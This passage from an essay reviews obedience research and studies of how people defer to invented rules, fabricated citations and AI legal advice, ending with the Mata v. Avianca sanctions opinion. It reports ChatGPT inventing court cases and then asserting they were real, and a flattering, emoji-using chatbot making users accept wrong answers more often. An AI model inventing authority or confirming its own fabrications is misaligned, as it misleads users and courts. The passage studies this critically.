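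No ethics board would now approve the full procedure. In 2009 Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, ran a partial replication that ended at 150 volts. Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* gives his result as about 70% and calls it comparable to Milgram's. The two percentages measure different things, because Milgram's 65% continued to 450 volts. All 40 men in Milgram's first study passed 150 volts, although their learner made no protest until 300. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used Burger's shortened procedure in Poland, and 36 of 40 participants reached 150 volts. The replications show that people will still start giving shocks when a professor asks them to, but can't show how many would continue to the end.

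### A voice on the telephone and a man in uniform

Milgram's experimenter made up the rules of his own study in front of the participants, so they never had to wonder whether the rules existed. The nurses in a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling could check the order they were given. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a "Dr Smith" whom none of them had met telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He told each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived. The label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules prohibited giving medication on a telephone order.

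Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one asked who Dr Smith was. When Hofling described the same scenario on paper to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. These forecasts were as poor as the Yale students', so a survey asking readers whether they would obey a chatbot's invented rule is likely to understate how many do.

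In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only this second group clearly deferred. The others failed to check the label they were holding, a problem that would call for a different remedy.

The result also depended heavily on the circumstances. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson had a caller give 18 nurses a similar order, but he used the name of a doctor they knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. Three things changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 resuscitation teams a wrong drug order, and 24 followed it.

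In Leonard Bickman's 1974 experiment, people obeyed a man more often when he was dressed as a guard than when he wore ordinary clothes, whether or not he stayed to watch them. Bickman concluded that the uniform worked by making the order seem legitimate. A statute number in a chatbot's answer may work the same way, although Bickman's subjects could see a person giving the order.

### Why people obey

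Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. On this account, a landlord who evicts a tenant under an invented rule will feel that the legislature is responsible for the eviction.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue instead that people follow an authority whose purpose they share. Milgram's participants thought they were helping science, and they suffered because they also cared about the learner. As evidence, Haslam and Reicher cite the prompts the experimenter used. The second, which appealed to the needs of the experiment, tended to work, whereas participants typically refused after the fourth, the only outright order. If participants had obeyed passively, the order should have worked best.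 In Caspar's later shock experiment, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), people who obeyed also often gave science as their reason, in 31 of 70 mentions.

The evidence from the prompts is weaker than it looks. Milgram always used them in sequence, so the only people who heard the fourth had already resisted three times. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, add that the fourth prompt broke a promise that participants could leave, and that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the study was supposedly a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain by devotion to science. But when Milgram asked participants to divide up the responsibility, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, which is a problem for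 Grzyb and Dolinski's own theory. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants may have judged responsibility differently while still at the machine.

A simpler possibility is that people obey to avoid a confrontation. According to figures that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of 54.61% of participants continued to the end in versions where stopping meant openly defying the experimenter, compared with 11.25% in versions where they could stop without a confrontation.

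These explanations lead to different predictions about invented rules. If Haslam and Reicher are right, someone who resents the tax office should be less willing to follow an invented tax rule than someone who thinks taxes are fair. If people obey mainly to avoid embarrassment, they should seldom obey chatbots, because they can close the window without offending anyone. Hofling's study of nurses suggests another reason for obedience, which none of the three explanations covers well. The nurses who noticed the overdose went ahead because they thought the doctor knew better, so the doctor's authority affected what they believed as well as what they did.

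Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the shared-purpose view online with no experimenter present, a setting much closer to a chatbot. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups and had to pick an insulting adjective for each. The series began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park. Every page had a "Stop Study" button. A banner attributed the research to either a "Cognitive Neuroscience Research Group" or a "Social Science Research Group", on the theory that people regard neuroscience as more scientific.

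In the first study, of 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group labelled 22.8 photographs on average and the social science group 18.1. A second study found the same effect, but a third did not. After seeing this result, Birney and colleagues suggested that social science had gained prestige during the pandemic. The completion rates may be more informative. Across the studies, 39% to 68% of participants insulted all 30 groups, although people in a pilot had rated their willingness to insult the family at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Written instructions and a banner were enough to keep many people at a task they probably disliked. But their clicks hurt nobody, so the figures are weak evidence of what people would do if a real person could be harmed.

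### A government agency that did not exist

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues made up the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an agency that supposedly looked after files needed for Social Security and Medicare benefits. Between October and December 2021, they contacted 644 people from a long-running study of ageing. The participants were 85.6 years old on average and had an average of 16 years of education. Most were white women, and about one in eight had dementia.

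Two letters told each person that someone might have breached their account and that they had to confirm their details by phone or on a website. The 223 people with a working email address received the same message there. A live agent also telephoned everyone up to twice, reported suspicious activity on the account and asked whether the person had authorised it. Yu and colleagues then sorted the participants by what happened on the phone:

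| Response | People | Share of 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answered nor called in | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent with skepticism and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke to the agent without skepticism, or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

We can learn little about deference from the 68.5% who did not engage, since someone who doesn't pick up the phone has not judged the agency. Among the 186 who answered a call, 94, or about half, fell into the last group, as did 12 of the 17 who called the agency themselves. Roughly 12% of all participants, or nearly four in ten of those who spoke to the agent, shared personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

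Yu and colleagues counted people as skeptical if they questioned the caller's intentions, asked what the agency was, or refused to cooperate, be recorded or give information. Asking what the agency was can expose an invented authority, but the caller was the least reliable person to ask. The groups did not differ significantly in years of education, but they did in awareness of scams. Awareness was lowest among people who engaged without skepticism, even after Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia.

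The one-half figure is the best available number for an invented institution, but it could be wrong in either direction. Yu and colleagues think it is too low, because real fraudsters borrow the names of real agencies and apply more pressure. It could also be too high as a measure of deference, because the last group included people who merely confirmed that they had not changed their account, a natural reply to a stranger who reports a suspicious change. There was also no comparison call from, say, a bank or a caller who named no organisation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an official name from that of a polite caller.

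For AI text, the letters and emails are at least as relevant as the calls. Of the 143 people who opened the email, 8 clicked the link, and only 17 of the 644 rang the number. The website recorded 246 visits, but Yu and colleagues could identify only 20 of the visitors, so the true response to the written messages was probably somewhat higher. Even so, people seem to have complied far more with a live voice than with the same claim in writing.

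### When a machine gives the orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, repeated the shortened Milgram procedure with a humanoid robot as the experimenter. Eighteen of the 20 people instructed by the robot pressed all ten switches, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by a human professor. Science in Poland reports that the refusals came late, at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor and twice at the eighth with the robot. The equal scores do not prove that a robot has as much authority as a professor, because the true rate in either group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and a difference is hard to detect with a task that nearly everybody completes.

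On a duller task, however, fewer people obeyed a robot supervisor (63%) than a human one (75%), and those under the robot worked more slowly and less effectively (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*).

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot's advice in an emergency. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had come in through. All 26 followed it. In further trials, most people did not leave the way they had come in,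 even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

Robinette and colleagues suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* suggests more ordinary explanations. Participants may have guessed that they were in no danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. The only thing the researchers found that made people doubt the robot was an obvious mistake during the emergency itself. An invented rule seldom contains an obvious mistake, and users may still believe a chatbot that they caught in an error a week earlier.

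### What carries over to AI text

Psychologists use "obedience" in a narrow sense. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines it as complying, after inner conflict, with a legitimate authority's demand that one finds immoral. A chatbot that invents a 28-day notice period makes no immoral demand, and the reader may feel no conflict. This ought to make compliance more likely than in Milgram's laboratory, where the learner's suffering was the main reason to stop. Obedience fell as the learner came closer: 26 of 40 participants obeyed when they heard only pounding, but 12 of 40 did when they had to hold the learner's hand down. A landlord who types an eviction notice at home does not see the tenant, so the tenant's distress may be less of a deterrent.

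**No one is present.** This should lower compliance with anything the reader would rather not do. Full obedience dropped from 25 of 40 to 9 of 40 when Milgram's experimenter left the room, and Yu's letters produced much less compliance than her callers did. Presence probably matters less to whether people believe what they are told. Hofling's doctor gave his order by phone, and the nurses who noticed the overdose still trusted his judgement. A reader alone with a chatbot may believe a rule is real but ignore it or look for a way round it, as the Cursor customers did when they cancelled.

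**The user asked the question.** This should raise compliance, because people who ask want an answer and have already chosen whom to trust. In a small example from Milgram's first study, the men usually turned to the experimenter for guidance when the learner stopped answering at 300 volts. He told them to count silence as a wrong answer, and 35 of the 40 then gave at least one more shock. In Yu's experiment, people who called the agency were more likely to comply than those it called (71% against 51%), but with only 17 callers the gap could be due to chance. The callers had also presumably believed the letter before they called. No experiment in this group randomly assigned people to ask for a ruling or to receive it unasked.

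**The AI reports a rule and does not command.** The evidence is mixed on whether this reduces compliance. When Milgram's experimenter gave no explicit direction, only 12% of participants went to 450 volts, compared with 49% when he did. This seems to suggest that information alone has little force. But participants who got no direction were free to choose, whereas a sentence such as "a landlord must give 28 days' written notice" leaves no choice and attributes the command to a legislature. It most resembles the second prompt, "The experiment requires that you continue", in which the experimenter also presents himself as passing on a requirement. If Haslam and Reicher are right about that prompt, a reported rule could work better than a direct order, because the reader won't resent the chatbot for giving orders. Nobody has compared the two wordings in AI output, though experiments on trust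 in AI answers could easily do so.

**The user can leave and check.** This should lower compliance if the user actually checks. Milgram's participants could leave too, but they had to defy a man to his face and had nobody else to consult. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could ask colleagues, and 16 of the 18 did not comply. But people may not use the chance to check. Half of Hofling's compliant nurses missed a warning printed on the box, and Robinette's participants walked away from a marked exit. A chatbot user has more time than either group, but may see no reason to check an answer that looks complete.

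Compliance also depends on what people find when they check a directive. Milgram's participants mostly stopped when someone openly contradicted the experimenter, whether a second experimenter who told them to stop or two other teachers who refused to continue. Someone who searches for an invented statute usually finds nothing, which is easier to explain away than a second authority saying no.

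## Measuring how far people defer to an AI's claim

Research on obedience can't show how many people would follow an invented rule they read on a screen. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing people real and invented rules in AI answers, with and without an official name attached. Researchers have tested related questions, such as whether people trust an answer more when it has citations and whether they would act on an AI's legal advice. The results are hard to combine, partly because some studies measured what people did and others measured what people said they would do.

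### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI answers to complete a task, such as choosing a car or identifying an illness. All 18 examined reliance. Six also examined verification and two examined skepticism, but none examined both.

Measuring reliance alone doesn't show why people followed or ignored a false claim. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 landlords about an invented 28-day notice period and 60 of them follow it. Some of the 60 may never have doubted the rule. Others may have doubted it but had no time to check, or may have searched and found a web page that repeats the mistake. A warning might help the landlords who never doubted the rule, but those who had no time to check need a quicker way to look it up. Some of the 40 who didn't follow the rule may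 still have believed it.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend recording skepticism, verification and reliance separately, and noting whether each attempt to verify succeeded. One experiment they summarise shows that people can doubt a claim and still rely on it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in an AI's answers to 77 people who were solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips. The people who relied on the AI most sometimes hesitated over the false information and then accepted it.

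Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In a study by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), people who used an AI search tool to choose cars reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

A reader can become skeptical because something in an answer looks wrong, or because they know that answers of that kind are often wrong. Invented laws and policies usually look right, so readers probably need to know already that, for instance, chatbots get section numbers wrong. The 18 studies in the review don't show how much this knowledge helps, because none of them compared different kinds of content. The review also found few studies of chatbots run by organisations, although people have most reason to believe these chatbots about a policy.

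Deference is harder to measure than reliance because it depends on why someone accepted a claim. A landlord may follow the 28-day rule because they believe a legislature made it, or because 28 days sounds fair. To separate these reasons, an experiment has to vary the rule's supposed source while keeping its content the same.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists often measure how much an answer changes someone's mind by the *weight of advice*. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask again:

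$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a landlord first guesses that the notice period is 14 days. A chatbot says 28, and he settles on 21. The weight of advice is (21 − 14) / (28 − 14) = 0.5, so he moved halfway to the chatbot's figure. A score of 0 would mean he ignored the chatbot, and a score of 1 would mean he adopted its figure.

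The same formula works for belief in a rule's existence if people express that belief as a probability. Someone who gives section 14(3) a 40% chance of existing, then 85% after the chatbot cites it, has moved 45 of the possible 60 points, which is a weight of 0.75.

A person who knows nothing about notice periods should move a long way towards a good source, so a high weight isn't a mistake in itself. The useful figure is the difference between the weights people give to real and invented rules. If they give real rules a weight of 0.8 and invented ones 0.2, they tell them apart well, but if they give invented ones 0.75, they hardly distinguish them.

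The measure is undefined when a person's first guess already matches the advice. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. Asking for a guess first may also make people think harder than they usually would.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how many people first disagree with the advice and then switch to it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes one such experiment by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and their colleagues. People in a simulated drone operation classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first choices were mostly right, but they reversed most of those the robot disputed.

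### Citations and trust

Citations are among the most common authority cues in AI answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how they affect trust, using 303 people from an online panel. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's group. Each citation was a number in square brackets that showed a web address when the mouse moved over it. Some people were shown random addresses taken from other participants' questions.

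Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

The paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the full results support this only weakly. Having a citation raised trust by 0.394 points and randomness lowered it by 0.268, so random citations appear to raise trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Ding and colleagues report no test of that difference, which is small enough to be due to chance. They did compare answers whose random citations people had checked with answers that had no citations. The checked answers scored slightly lower (7.55 against 7.73), but the difference was not significant.

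Even the penalty for random citations is puzzling. A random citation looked just like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. To produce an average drop of 0.268, people would have had to cut their ratings of the answers they checked by nearly three points. But the random answers they checked scored only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the people in each group. The analysis also seems to treat one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are.

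The experiment is good evidence that a visible citation raises trust a little and that few people check it. It can't show that a false citation raises trust as much as a true one. An invented statute would be harder to spot than a random web address, because its name would fit the question.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because doubtful people may check more. Finding a random citation didn't significantly lower people's trust in later answers.

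### Who checks, and whether it works

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that 12 students who used nine AI systems had similarly low rates of hovering over references and clicking on them. The students had been asked to assess whether each answer was accurate, which should have encouraged checking. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction ratings mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

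People may check AI claims much less often in ordinary use. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chapekis and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source.

A low average rate of checking can hide large differences between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted pages other than AI tools on every question, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to open other pages, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to. People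 probably check less in daily life, since the participants knew about the tracking and had a search button next to the chatbot.

People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but those who consulted more AI sources were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so this doesn't mean that a second chatbot is better than a statute book for checking a law. It does show that the number of page visits measures only how much people tried to verify an answer. The question closest to law asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and people did especially badly on it when the chatbot gave the wrong year.

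Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Most people who checked used other sources, which is good practice for legal claims.

### Legal advice from an AI or a lawyer

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested AI legal advice on lay people. They prepared 18 short problems about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions posted online. GPT-4o and three British lawyers each answered them. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK read nine answers of each kind and rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half knew whether an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. A second experiment, with 78 people, repeated the version in which participants did not know the source.

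| Did readers know the source? | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| No (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| No (78 people, repeat) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Yes (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden, but there was no significant difference when they knew the source. The AI label doesn't seem to have put people off, since the AI's advice scored slightly higher with the label than without it. The lawyers' advice gained more from being labelled, perhaps because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer.

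People could partly tell lawyers' advice from an AI's. In a third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to be a lawyer's. From these ratings, Schneiders and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that someone would rate a lawyer's answer higher than an AI's, compared with 50% by guessing.

Nobody knows why people preferred the AI's advice. It was shorter than the lawyers' advice, averaging 124 words to their 170, and scored as harder to read, so readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge, which may have made their advice less appealing. The experiments measured only how willing people said they were to act on the advice, and Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether it was accurate.

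At least one of the AI's answers seems to contain invented legal authority. The question mentioned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated this name and wrote that the section makes it an offence to cause unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer assumed that the ticket meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of traffic orders. GPT-4o accepted a doubtful legal premise in the question, as the models in Dahl's study often did.

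Schneiders and colleagues have published every rating, so a first direct measurement of how far people defer to invented law would take little work. Lawyers could mark which of the 18 AI answers contain invented law, and a researcher could then compare the ratings for those answers with those for the rest. Eighteen answers are too few to settle the question, but a large gap in either direction would be informative.

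### Explanations and visible reasoning

An explanation can make people accept more answers, including wrong ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people an AI's answers to questions about three conservation articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To help them check, one group could open the full article, another saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation. That AI was told to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one.

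Irons and colleagues report how many answers each group accepted and how many it classified correctly. From these two figures one can estimate how many wrong answers people accepted. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7a + 0.3w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7a + 0.3(1 - w)$$

Solving for *a* and *w* gives the last two columns of this table, which are approximate:

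| What people could see | Acceptance | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups, because people with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, including the right ones. An experiment on invented rules that reported only overall accuracy could miss this effect. People with the explanation were also the fastest, taking about 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for those with the article, and were just as confident. They had no access to the article, so they were like a customer who can only ask a second chatbot whether the first one's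 policy is real.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a model's answers. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

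This can be consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that people trust an answer more when it has citations. Trust can rise on average while reliance on wrong answers falls, provided that some people read the sources and the sources are good. Kim and colleagues note that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. No genuine source supports an invented rule, so a citation for it may raise trust without reducing reliance on it.

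Many chatbots now also display a summary of their "reasoning", which Lack and colleagues argue can encourage deference. A line such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" makes the system look as if it can think. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do, and claims that AI outperforms experts encourage this belief. Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who discusses the view that an expert's opinion should replace a person's own weighing of the evidence. This view is close to Raz's account of how a directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting.

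The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. Some of the medical research they cite is suggestive. In one study, some participants responded to an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying "the model must know something I don't". In another, by Xu and colleagues, AI explanations led lay people to defer more, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Lack and colleagues also cite Ding's paper as evidence that completely random content can create trust, but its results don't establish this.

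### What makes people defer less

General warnings are the easiest measure for a company to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that they work. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people more skeptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI misinformation still influenced them about as much.

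Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions on 400 people who were solving logic problems and estimating quantities: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that marked uncertain words in the model's output, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

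A short lesson on how chatbots work may not help either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), secondary-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce over-reliance.

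Warnings about a particular weakness seem more promising. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The maths warning had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths. Some said they already trusted ChatGPT with maths, and others said the time limit had stopped them from checking. A warning that chatbots invent section numbers might likewise fail with readers who are in a hurry or think chatbots are good at law.

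Cabrera and colleagues (2023) went further and described the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. For legal answers, a description might read, "This assistant often cites a real case for a point that the case does not make." The reader would then know to open the case, whereas a general warning doesn't show what to check. No one has tested such a description on legal claims, and the evidence from other fields is limited.

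A chatbot's tone can also affect how much people defer to it. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants used a warm version that praised their questions and added emojis. When it was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Hedging can make people defer less. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of Kim's team, in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered trust in the AI and made users more accurate.

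Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people feedback after every item and paid them for correct answers. Shaw told Scientific American that both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but neither eliminated it. Someone who follows an invented rule at home has a weaker incentive to check it, because feedback may come only when someone else challenges the rule, if ever. Even lawyers continue to file invented cases, though they can face sanctions for it.

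### The missing experiment

To measure deference to invented authority, an experiment should compare four groups, varying whether the rule is real and whether an otherwise identical instruction names an institution.

In one version, researchers would pay people to prepare old letters for an online archive with an AI assistant's help. The archive would have a real Records Standards Office with a rulebook that anyone can search. Partway through, the assistant would tell everyone to black out all the street names, a dull job that takes ten minutes and earns nothing extra. It would tell two of the four groups that the office requires this, and give the other two a neutral phrase of the same length, such as a remark about the letters in the batch.

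In each condition, the office has adopted the rule and put it in the rulebook for only half of the people. The assistant can therefore give two people identical wording when the rule is real for one and invented for the other. Apart from chance, the two groups can differ only if people consult the rulebook.

The researchers would log whether people open the rulebook and whether they reach the right page, which separates attempted from successful verification. They would measure reliance by whether people black out the street names. They could measure skepticism by counting the people who question the rule in the chat and by asking everyone after the task whether they had doubted it.

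Now suppose that the rule is invented and each group has 200 people. These figures are illustrative. With the office named, 124 people comply (62%), and without it 82 do (41%). The difference is 21 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 11 to 31 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true effect of the name could be modest or very large.

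The best estimate is that naming the office raised compliance by 21 percentage points, from about 41% to 62%. It would be wrong to report that 62% of people deferred to the office, because about 41% would have complied without hearing of it, perhaps because they trusted the assistant or thought hiding street names was sensible. A fifth group given no instruction would show how many people black out street names anyway.

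Testing whether checking protects people would take a much larger experiment. Suppose that, when the office is named, 66% of people comply with a real rule and 62% with an invented one. With 200 people per group, the interval for this 4-point gap runs from about −5 to 13, too wide to show whether checking made any difference. The researchers would need about 2,250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

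Several mistakes could spoil the result:

- The text in one group is longer or more formal. The office's name would then get the credit for an effect of style, a problem that also affects the comparison between GPT-4o and the lawyers.
- The researchers ask what people would do and don't observe what they do. Hofling's study of nurses showed how far apart the two can be.
- A question about whether the rule is real comes before people act. It suggests to them that the rule may be false.
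- The instruction is so easy or sensible that almost everyone follows it, which leaves the name little room to increase compliance.
- People think that the researchers wrote the assistant's messages. They may then be obeying the researchers, whatever the assistant says about the office.
- The analysis leaves out people who quit. Someone who suspects that the rule is invented may simply close the page, so dropping these people would make compliance look higher than it was.
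- The experiment uses only one office and one rule. The result might then depend on that particular name, so the researchers should rotate several.

The archive's rule is a form of company policy, and a statute or court order might persuade more people. To test this, researchers would have to tell some participants about laws that don't exist. They would need to tell those participants that the law was invented before anyone left, and to choose one that couldn't harm anyone who missed the correction.

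## What court sanctions show about deference and harm

Court opinions record in detail how some lawyers came to rely on invented law. Judges write these opinions when they decide on *sanctions*, which are penalties for misconduct, such as a fine, an order to pay costs, dismissal of a claim or referral for discipline. The opinions quote sworn testimony and sometimes the exact requests lawyers typed into a chatbot. The lawyers wanted lenient treatment, though, so their accounts of what they believed aren't always reliable.

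### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

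Steven Schwartz wrote the response. He normally worked in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the documents.

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue" that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It agreed in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support" and to "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. He had worded both requests as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT did not correct him.

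On 1 March LoDuca filed the response and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked its style and grammar but had read none of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the filing. Schwartz later testified that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He said he had never thought ChatGPT could invent a case.

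Castel's court searched for the cases too, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, when Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to a statement that Schwartz had written, with copies or excerpts of eight decisions attached. The text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* should have alarmed anyone who read it. It starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a complaint by an Anish Varghese who missed a flight because of overbooking, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but the sworn statement left this out. On 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, Schwartz first admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases.

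In the best-known part of the story, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. His screenshots show ChatGPT replying that they were and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had them. But the screenshots have no dates, and Schwartz gave two incompatible accounts of them. In May he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before filing and believed the answer. In June he wrote that he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. It also makes the exchange poor evidence that Schwartz believed ChatGPT's answer.

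Schwartz's failed search is better evidence of deference, because admitting to it harmed his case. He looked for *Varghese*, found nothing, and assumed the problem was with his access. Castel believed only part of this account, finding that by late April Schwartz knew the cases probably didn't exist and avoided confirming it. LoDuca deferred to Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and may never have thought about ChatGPT.

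Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. The court dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. Castel wrote that fake opinions waste the time of the other side and the court, and that the client may lose the chance to make genuine arguments. He added that someone might disobey a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it was authentic. Fake cases are also hard to contain. The lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fakes as authorities in their own brief, then caught the mistake.

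### How many cases, and whose

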